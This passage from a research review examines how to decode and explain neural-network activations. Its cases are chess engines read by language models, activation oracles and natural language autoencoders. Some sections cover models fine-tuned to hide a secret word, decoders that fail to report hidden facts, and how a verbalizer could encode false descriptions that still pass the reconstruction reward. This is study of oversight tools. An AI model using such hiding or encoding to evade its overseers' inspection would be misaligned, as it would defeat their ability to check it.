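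When commenting on games, LLAMIA learned to try an alternative move and consult the engine again more often than it used any other strategy, while the text-only version learned to mostly follow the engine's top recommendation, whatever the task. Some of the gap in commentary may therefore come from LLAMIA's better queries as well as the richer output it receives.

### What the controls rule out

Adding 32 tokens might help simply by giving the language model more numbers to work with. To test this, the team trained several other versions with reinforcement learning.

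| What the language model received | Puzzle interest | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| No engine | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 32 tokens from a board encoder | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Engine's text only | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Engine's 32 tokens only | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Both, with 8 of the 32 tokens swapped | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Both, with 4 of the 32 tokens swapped | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Both (the full system) | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The board encoder, ChessCLIP, is a network that represents chess positions but is not an engine. It also supplied 32 tokens, but they helped much less than the engine's, so the extra capacity doesn't explain LLAMIA's scores. For the swapped versions, the team replaced some tokens during training with tokens from other, randomly chosen chess positions. The scores fell as they swapped more tokens, although the language model still received 32.

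Harini and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as a collapse toward the text-only version. Even with eight tokens swapped, both scores stayed closer to the full system's than to the text-only version's. They don't report a version with all 32 swapped. Still, together with the board encoder result, this is good evidence that LLAMIA uses information specific to Lc0's activations.

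This doesn't mean that Lc0 represents how interesting a puzzle is. The team also trained a small two-layer network to predict interest from the same layer of BT4, and its correlation was −0.07. LLAMIA probably combines the activations with what its language model has learned about chess and people. If it wrote that a puzzle was beautiful, the activations might have contributed to that judgment without representing the puzzle's beauty.

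In another example, the team gave LLAMIA one position and asked it to play as a person rated 2000, then as one rated 1100. The language model's attention to the 32 tokens concentrated on the pieces involved in a checkmate at 2000 and spread to other material at 1100. Lc0's activations were identical both times, so the difference came entirely from the language model.

### Twelve players read the comments

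GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence that the comments are good, because the team had trained both versions to raise those scores. A study with human readers provides better evidence. Twelve club players rated at least 1700 compared comments from LLAMIA and its text-only version on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's comment in 72.2% of the 180 judgments and had no preference in 10%.

On five-point scales, they gave LLAMIA 4.30 for accuracy and the twin 3.20. The gap was wider for insight, at 4.20 against 2.50. The 1.1-point gap in accuracy is large for this scale, though the paper's main text describes the two systems as comparable. The 180 judgments come from only a dozen people and 15 positions, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent judgments would.

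Harini and colleagues think the wider gap for insight shows that Lc0's strategic reasons are preserved in its activations but not in its text. However, the players rated whether a comment "reveals something strategically non-obvious about this position." They could judge the chess in a comment but had no way to tell whether the insight came from Lc0.

The players also read comments and estimated who was winning. LLAMIA's comments conveyed a better assessment in complex positions, where the players' estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with Stockfish's evaluations, compared with 0.28 after the twin's comments and 0.15 with no comment. In simple positions, the two systems were almost equal. The test used only five positions at each level of complexity, but it is more informative than a preference because it measures what readers learned.

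### Learning to read the board

QUEEN (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*) passes the position only to BT5, another Lc0 network. Its language model, SmolLM3, has to get all its information about the position from BT5's activations, whereas LLAMIA's language model can also read the position as text.

The connection uses cross-attention, a mechanism by which one network selects information from another. The team inserted 16 cross-attention blocks into the language model. Early layers of the engine feed early layers of the language model, and later layers feed later ones. Each block changes the language model's activations d as follows:

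d′ = d + tanh(α) · A(d, e).

Here e stands for the activations from one engine layer, A(d, e) is the information the block selects from them, and α is a learned number. Training starts with α at zero, which makes tanh(α) zero, so the block has no effect at first. Its influence then grows gradually.

The team then froze both networks and trained the connecting blocks on questions, in four stages, to extract information. They also gave the language model new tokens for the squares and pieces.

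| Stage | Example | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves now | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after given moves | After White's bishop goes to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Moves after given moves | After White's pawn goes from e3 to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

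A program produced and checked every answer, so the training data contained no invented facts. But the answers all follow from the rules of chess, and a language model could work them out after reconstructing the board from the activations. None of the questions is about which line Lc0 is considering or what raised its evaluation.

### Seven rounds of search

To teach the system to write explanations, which the question stages had not done, the team asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze 15,000 positions. They kept 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake, which they defined as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points according to Stockfish. Training on these analyses gave the system a rating of 1782.

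It then went through seven rounds of what the team calls search distillation. In each round, the current version analyzes a position, proposes three promising moves, and writes a separate analysis of the position after each one. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, under instructions to add nothing new. Training on the merged text teaches the system to write in one pass what previously took several. If one of the later analyses contains a mistake, the program starts again from that position.

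The merged explanation must recommend the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation, v(s′), where s′ is the position after the move. If the three evaluations are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68, it should recommend the first move. The calculation resembles the Bellman update, a standard step in reinforcement learning that computes a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

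Qwen must keep this choice "even if a child's narrative sounds more favorable," where a child is one of the three later positions. In QUEEN's training data, a comparison of numbers therefore determines the move, and the merged prose comes afterwards. The prose does describe the consequences of each move, but a reason in it, such as better control of the center, may have had nothing to do with the numbers.

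Stockfish also checks the main line of each merged explanation. The team discards the explanation if its line is worse than the one the system wrote before the search. This filters out bad moves, but no comparable check applies to statements about ideas, such as a claim that a move creates a fork.

### Better moves than reasons

Over the seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, falling only in the fifth round. The team estimated each rating from 32 games against eight chess engines. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. The median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730. QUEEN still plays worse than the Lc0 network inside it, and Bhaskar and colleagues regard this gap as a form of verbalization debt.

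Lc0's activations were essential to this result. The team also trained a version that received a written list of the pieces and their squares instead of the activations. Tested before the search rounds, it had a rating of 514, compared with 1782 for the version with activations, and avoided a mistake on the first move in 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9%. The list contained the whole position, so missing information about the board cannot explain the difference. But removing the engine also removed the cross-attention blocks, which have about 470 million trainable parameters. LLAMIA's board encoder is a cleaner control because it kept the connection and changed only what went through it.

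QUEEN's explanations were weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. For structural coherence, which concerns the moves and variations discussed, QUEEN and Sol both scored 3.51. For conceptual coherence, which concerns whether the text uses ideas such as forks and outposts correctly, QUEEN scored 2.76 and Sol 3.61. Sol may have favored its own style when grading itself, but it also scored Gemini (3.30) and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94) above QUEEN on conceptual coherence, even though Luna's rating of 1822 is far below QUEEN's.

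Bhaskar and colleagues explain that the search rounds can't teach QUEEN to describe ideas it has never seen, and that false descriptions can pass from one round to the next through the merged text. One published explanation includes the false claim that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. QUEEN had placed the knight correctly but described the square wrongly.

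The team also trained a second version of QUEEN without Sol's analyses. It learned from template sentences about features that Stockfish scores, such as mobility and king safety. After three search rounds, it was rated 2497 and the main version 2346. The paper prints both versions' explanations of one position, and both recommend moving the queen to c2. The main version's reasons are that the queen supports the center and prepares to connect the rooks. The other version's explanation also mentions the center but adds that the move avoids committing a rook to the d-file too early, whereas in the main version's line White puts a rook there on the next move.

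Both versions read the same engine activations for a given position, so the differences between their explanations must come from how the team trained the language models. Either explanation might be good advice, but a reader who wanted to know why Lc0 rates the queen move highly would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Whose choice does QUEEN explain?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN works out Lc0's preferred move and then makes up an explanation for it. They collected 1,000 positions where at least five moves had expected win rates within 3% of the best one. QUEEN chose Lc0's move in 46.2% of them, another of the top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They take this as evidence that QUEEN does not simply reproduce Lc0's choice.

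The result rules out exact copying, but an imperfect copy could produce similar figures. When several moves are almost equally good, Lc0 may prefer one by only a small margin, and a slight error in reading its activations would put a different move first. Picking at random among five or more equally good moves would match Lc0 at most 20% of the time, so the 46.2% match rate suggests that Lc0's preference considerably influences the choice. Positions where Lc0 strongly prefers a bad move would make a better test, because a copy would choose that move too, while a system that evaluated the moves independently would often choose another.

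The test also does not show where the reasons come from, since a system can choose a move independently and still make up the explanation. In the published example, QUEEN describes the position, names the queen move as best, and then compares it with two alternatives. It writes from left to right, so the written comparison cannot have influenced the choice. A similar comparison may have happened inside the network beforehand, but the text is not evidence of that.

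If QUEEN chooses its own moves, its explanations are less informative about Lc0. In 53.8% of the test positions, QUEEN justified a move that Lc0 would not have chosen, so its text could at best explain QUEEN's choice, not Lc0's. Even where the two agreed, they may have reached the move in different ways. The agreement test therefore suggests that QUEEN is more a player than an interpreter of Lc0.

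### Using an engine and explaining it

The controls in both papers show that Lc0's activations contain useful information and that the combined system's performance depends on it. An explanation of the engine must also be faithful to it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about decoders for language models, tests faithfulness by altering the internal state that an explanation refers to. Neither chess paper tests any of its system's sentences this way.

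Harini and colleagues write that LLAMIA can give other language models "indirect but faithful access" to the engine's expertise. Their controls support the claim of access, because the comments improve when the activations are present. But a comment can reflect that expertise and still misstate why the engine prefers a move.

The distinction matters in practice when Lc0 finds a winning move internally but plays a different one, as Sandmann and colleagues observed in thousands of puzzles. In 77.5% of these, the preferences at the second-to-last layer, which LLAMIA reads, were closer to the recommendations of a full search than the final output was. Sandmann's team studied an older network than BT4, but they found the same kind of puzzle in several Lc0 networks.

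If BT4 behaves the same way, LLAMIA could explain a winning sacrifice that BT4's last layer rejects. The explanation would help someone studying the position, but not an engineer trying to find out why the engine missed the sacrifice.

### Editing the engine and watching the sentence

The missing experiment would edit Lc0's activations, then have the rest of Lc0 compute a move and the language model write a new explanation, both from the edited activations. The Sokoban experiments did the first half by changing a plan and recording its effect on the agent's route. The other half is to check whether the explanation changes too.

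Suppose the explanation gives a certain reason for Lc0's move, and the experimenter removes the activations that encode that reason.

| | The explanation drops the reason | The explanation keeps the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Lc0's move changes** | The language model probably read the reason from the engine, and the move depended on it. | The move depended on the reason, but the language model probably got it from somewhere else. |
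| **Lc0's move stays the same** | The language model probably read the reason from the engine, but there is no sign that the move depended on it. | There is no sign that the reason came from the engine or affected the move. |

Lin and colleagues have already found suitable activations in BT4, the network that LLAMIA reads. In the position where White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, the mate works because a bishop on d3 also controls h7. Three features carry information about the bishop's control to the activations for h7. The team changed features with the formula

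h̃ = h + α a w,

where h is the original activations, a is how strongly the feature is active, and w is the direction in which it pushes them. Setting α to −1 deletes the feature's contribution, and −2 reverses it. Reversing all three features lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 0.7%. If LLAMIA had explained the move by saying that the bishop protects the queen, a faithful explanation should no longer give that reason after the edit.

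Even if the move and the sentence changed together, the sentence could still be a rationale. LatentBridge's first training stage taught the system to read Lc0's preferred move from the activations. After an edit, the language model might read the new preferred move and generate a made-up reason for it.

Comparing two edits that affect the move in the same way would help rule this out. Lin and colleagues' other edit, which made h7 look as if a black rook defended it, also made the mating move less likely. A language model that reads only the move would probably give much the same explanation after either edit. One that reads the reasons should mention the rook's defense after one edit and the bishop's lack of support after the other. The experimenter would need to adjust the strength of the edits until their effects on the move were about equal.

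*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a related standard for language models that explain their own answers. An explanation meets the standard if a known cause, which the experimenter controls separately, enters the computation that writes it, even if the text never names that cause. The paired edits for chess would be a stricter test, because the text would have to change in the right way.

The test should also cover factors that the explanation leaves out, as the rule from Cheah and colleagues does for inserted factors. For chess, an experimenter could edit a range of candidate factors, one at a time, and compute

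D = (average effect of the factors the explanation names) − (average effect of the factors it omits),

where the effect is the change in the probability of Lc0's original move. A positive D would mean that the explanation tends to pick out what matters. White's pawn on g2 shows why the omitted factors belong in the comparison. Deleting the feature for that pawn cuts the probability of Lc0's first choice, a pawn capture, from 35.8% to 1.2%, but a human commentator would be unlikely to mention the g2 pawn as a reason for the capture.

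Each edit would need a control, such as a random change of the same size, because any disturbance may change what a language model writes. The edit would also need to be narrow. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) warns, about a related test for decoders of language models, that an edit that changes more than the claim under test can make explanations look several times better grounded than they are. Because the wording varies between runs, the experimenter should generate many explanations and count how often each reason appears.

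LLAMIA normally receives the written position and the engine's text, both of which would contradict the edited activations. The version that received only the 32 tokens from the engine performed almost as well and would be a better choice, but the experimenter would still have to withhold the written position. QUEEN has no written board, but it reads activations from every stage of the engine. After an edit in a middle layer, its language model could still find the original position in earlier layers, so the experimenter would have to block those connections or make the edit at the start. Researchers would also have to find the relevant features in BT5, since Lin's come from BT4. LLAMIA's models were not yet public when Bhaskar and colleagues wrote their paper.

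A similar edit could test whether the lines of future moves that QUEEN writes come from the engine's look-ahead. Building on look-ahead experiments by Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann's team cut a single connection that carries information from the destination square of the player's next move back to that of the current move. The cut removed the winning move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles where look-ahead was present and the second-to-last layer still favored the winning move. If QUEEN's lines do come from the engine's look-ahead, an equivalent cut in BT5 should often change them. If QUEEN keeps writing the same line, its language model is probably calculating the moves itself.

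## Tests of activation decoders on language models

Researchers have tested activation decoders most closely on language models. In this setting, an experimenter can train a fact into the target model (the network whose activations the decoder reads), keep the fact out of the text, and check whether the decoder reports it. The controls for LLAMIA and QUEEN included no such test. The faults found with language models may well also occur with game-playing agents, because the decoder is a language model in both cases.

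### What the training rewards

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model and give it a prompt that contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this statement true?" If v is an activation from the target and h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, the oracle continues from

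h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

so only the direction of v matters. The team trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the place the activations came from. Training rewards correct answers, and nobody needs to understand the target's computation to know what the correct answers are. An oracle could do well by working out what the text was and answering from that.

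A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, train two networks together. The verbalizer writes a description z of one activation h, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the description alone. Training reduces the error

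L = ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. An untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the team first trained it on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that brought R(z) closer to h. By the end, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30% to 40% after the summaries. No part of this reward depends on whether a sentence is true.

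### A secret word

Karvonen and colleagues based one of their tests on the party game Taboo. They used 20 copies of the language model Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about one word, such as "moon", without writing it. They ran each copy on prompts that didn't contain the word, passed the activations to the oracle, and asked it for the word. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. Its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

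This test is strong because the answer is known exactly and appears nowhere in the text. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out that an oracle that only rebuilds the prompt will answer wrongly, and that without activations the oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. Any accuracy above 5% must therefore come from the activations.

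Success in the game is evidence about what information the network contains, but not about what any particular reply depended on. The oracle was still wrong 79% of the time.

### Answers from the rebuilt text

The main objection to activation decoders is that they may describe the input and add their own knowledge, revealing nothing else about the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two predecessors of the activation oracle: Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a copy of the model without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the copy to answer questions about them.

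Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier work, which covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For example, the target processes a text that mentions the United States, and the decoder has to answer "dollar" from the target's activations. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61% and the baseline 68%. A model can therefore do as well as LIT on this benchmark without access to the target's activations.

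A decoder doesn't receive the text, so the next experiment tested whether activations contain enough of it. The team trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama model, which again averaged 64% over the six kinds of fact. LIT's score is therefore no evidence that it does more than rebuild the text and answer from it, although the result doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

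In the third experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people that gave each person a country, a favorite food and four other attributes. One version used attributes typical for each person's name, another shuffled those attributes among the people, and the last used invented names and attributes. The table shows how often Llama gave the right country.

| Facts the target had learned | Text only, no activations | LIT |
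|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% |

The team confirmed by questioning the target directly that it had learned the invented facts, but neither decoder reported any of them. When the decoders were given activations from a target trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. The answers were apparently guesses based on the name, much as GPT-4 assumed that any agent in a rescue game was trying to rescue people.

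Li and colleagues then ran the reverse test, training the decoder on invented facts that the target had never seen. A faithful decoder would have scored zero, since the target's activations could not contain these facts. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. The decoder had learned at most ten values for each attribute, so lucky guesses account for some of this, but even the guesses used foods and countries that only the decoder had learned.

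### The reply

Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper, from 2025. The original data were not public, so they built their own shuffled set of 100 fictional people. They gave the fine-tuned target a prompt containing only a name, then asked the oracle about the person. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no decoder training to about 14% with all three training tasks. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the extra tasks made no clear difference for that model.

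They also argue that the target models may partly explain the failures. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but fell to near chance when the same questions required a yes-or-no answer, so the facts may not have been encoded firmly enough for a decoder to read. On a similar dataset, Li and colleagues' own linear probes had reached only about 25%.

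The reply and the secret-word game both show that decoders sometimes report facts that were never in the text. This refutes the strongest version of the objection, but the weaker version still holds because, at 14% accuracy, about six in seven answers are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often guesses because they did not train it to express uncertainty.

One remedy is to train the decoder on questions where reconstructing the text helps less. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. Training on these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244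 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and other changes raised it to 0.435. The new oracle was less vague and made up fewer details, but Bauer and colleagues say it still hallucinates frequently.

### Good reasoning, wrong answer

In July 2026, researchers tested decoders on language models answering about 900 competition mathematics problems. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could look for it only in the activations. For Qwen3-8B, they asked an activation oracle what the model was computing, step by step.

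When the oracle received activations from the text of the problem, it reliably wrote good reasoning that led to the correct answer. It seemed to do this just as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong. If the oracle had been reporting Qwen's reasoning, what it wrote in those cases should usually have contained a mistake or broken off. It more likely rebuilt the problem and solved it itself.

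When the oracle received activations only from later positions, it sometimes explained a different problem. For example, Qwen had to find how many teams of at most eight a school needs for 128 students. Qwen correctly answered 16, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and got 4.

These chains are rationales in the same sense as the Frogger sentences, except that the oracle first had to recover the problem from activations. The Frogger generator at least received the agent's actual move, whereas the oracle's reasoning often led to an answer the model had not given. An explainer that reads only activations may therefore still be no more faithful than one that writes from the board.

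The researchers also tested NLAs. On the 123 easiest problems, when Gemma 3 27B answered correctly, descriptions of its activations hinted at reasoning that could have produced the answer in 76% of cases, compared with 14% when it answered incorrectly. Gemma may have done less recognizable reasoning before its wrong answers. But confabulation would produce the same pattern, because reasoning that leads to a correct answer is easier to invent.

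One description did seem to explain a mistake. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which pass a common test for primes without being prime, and 561 is the smallest of them. The researchers edited the mistake out of the description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. When they applied that change, Gemma answered 6.

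The Carmichael example does not prove that the description had identified the cause. Across 65 problems, edits of this kind corrected Gemma's answer 11 times, and edits taken from another problem chosen at random corrected it 10 times. Disturbing the activations often changed the answer, whatever the description contained.

### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Other edits of this kind gave better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the word. The team changed every mention of the rabbit in the description to a mouse and applied the corresponding change to the activations. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". However, the edit worked only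 about half the time, and some of the results were odd.

An edit that contains the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", so a second experiment avoided this. Under the model's instructions, even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, and had a larger effect than a random change to the activations. In that case, the output depended on something the description had identified.

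In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic into single claims and compare them with the text the target had been reading. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. But another language model, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

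The rate of unsupported claims probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activations. A report that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" would count as unsupported even if it were correct, because the word isn't in the text yet. But many of the unsupported claims are clearly false statements about the text. For example, one source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of these wrong names end much like the real one, which may help the reconstructor.

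The reward has no way to penalize this. Suppose that the verbalizer swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in every description it wrote. Call the swap σ. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it could learn to swap the words back:

R′(σ(z)) = R(z).

The error ‖h − R(z)‖² would be the same for every activation, and every sentence about rabbits or mice would be false. Training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial way of writing, which discourages such codes but also helps preserve any errors it had from the start.

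Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by changing the guesses used for the initial training. An NLA first trained only on implausible statements reconstructed activations nearly as well as one first trained on plausible ones, although reinforcement learning raised its share of plausible statements only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In NLAs with the ordinary initial training, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. They tested only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and larger models may behave differently.

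Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French to check for hidden codes, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. It isn't evidence that the descriptions are true, because paraphrasing and translation preserve false claims too.

They also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the reward slightly favors true claims. Even so, the rate of false claims in their own NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

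The reward can also overlook true information. Lek and colleagues show this for activations scaled to length 1, as they are in an NLA. Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a description, and u the reconstructor's single guess, also of length 1. The expected error is

E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2μ·u,

and the best possible guess brings it down to 2 − 2‖μ‖. Only the average matters. Suppose that four activations are equally likely and point left, right, up and down. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the description earns nothing. In the same way, an NLA for a Sokoban agent might get no credit for a true statement that a box will move sideways, if the activations for left and right were opposites.

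Lek and colleagues changed the reward to fix this. Their reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to help remove the noise, so "horizontal" becomes useful. The descriptions were about as informative as before, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, which is still a majority.

### What a decoder leaves out

Decoders can omit information as well as add it, and more training on the network they are meant to read can make this worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word, expecting the oracles to specialize in that word. For models trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles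 trained on a model with the same secret.

The recovery rates are much higher than the 21% from Karvonen and colleagues, perhaps partly because these activations came from the target's replies, which could include hints. The important result is the drop, which was specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and an oracle trained on "moon" tended to do the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences were smaller.

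Probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it, and undoing the oracle's training in a few middle layers partly restored the word to the output. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle fails at turning its internal information into words. It may have learned to ignore the secret's trace, which was present in every training activation but never affected the correct answers.

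If that is the cause, decoders for game agents could have the same problem. A decoder trained on the CoinRun agent's activations might learn to leave out the agent's constant tendency to go right, because mentioning it would never help distinguish states. So if a decoder doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the agent doesn't depend on it.

### How sure is the oracle?

A decoder that is often wrong would still be useful if its confidence indicated which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring that confidence in the secret-word game, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method. The table shows three of them. Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

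| Target and oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, choosing from 20 words | Separation, stated confidence | Separation, agreement of 20 samples | Separation, choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

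Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle answered 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher ratings on average when its answer was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared worked much better. In one example, where the secret was "blue", the oracle gave a confidence rating of 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while the agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

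The method that worked best was to have the program score all 20 candidate words and pick the most probable. This also made the oracles more accurate. When they answered freely, they often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password" even though the activations pointed more strongly to the right one. But an investigator who doesn't know what a network is hiding would have no list of candidates to score.

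Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

Agreement among samples works as a filter here because the oracle's general knowledge doesn't make the right word more likely. The filter would be less reliable for chess. A language model that associates a knight in the center with good play might mention the knight in all 20 samples, whether or not the knight affected the engine's choice.

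### When the network plays a game

Some of these difficulties are smaller when the target model plays a game. The game state is known exactly, so a program can check every claim about where the pieces are, and there is little dispute about what can be inferred from the input. Experimenters can also change one piece and record the agent's new move, which is easier to score than a change in a paragraph of text.

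A game version of the secret-word test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could train agents with different goals, as Kim and colleagues did in Crafter, and pick states in which all the agents make the same move. The decoder would then have to name each agent's goal from its activations. A decoder that only reconstructed the game state from the activations and wrote a sensible reason for the move could do no better than chance.

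The risk that the decoder answers from its own knowledge instead of the activations is higher for chess than for an obscure puzzle, because language models are trained on a huge amount of chess commentary and very little text about obscure puzzles. The risk remains even if the decoder plays chess badly, because writing a plausible reason for a good move takes far less skill than finding the move.

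The lack of a shared vocabulary makes other problems worse. Activation oracles and NLAs start as copies of their targets, so they already process similar activations. When Li and colleagues used Ministral to decode Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy fell from 41–84%, depending on the kind of fact, to 0–20%. Ministral and Llama are both language models trained on similar text. A chess network does not process text, so its decoder has to learn the whole translation from pairs of activations and sentences.

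Training the decoder also requires example sentences. The obvious sources, human commentary and a language model's analysis, explain the position rather than the network. A decoder trained on them starts out writing rationales, and Zhang and Turner's results suggest that rewarding it for reconstruction afterwards would not correct those rationales.

Small differences may be the hardest to capture. In the mathematics test, the researchers varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem. For all three NLAs they tried, the average activation across these variants was closer to the actual activation than the NLA's reconstruction was, so the NLAs' errors were larger than the differences produced by changing the price. In chess, one pawn can decide the move, as White's pawn on g2 did in Lin and colleagues' example. A description could omit such a pawn and still reconstruct most of the activation.

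Finally, a game network may depend on features that people have no word for, like the Sokoban channels that Taufeeque's team could not interpret. A decoder can only describe such a feature in existing words, so it may produce a familiar term that fits the position but not the feature.
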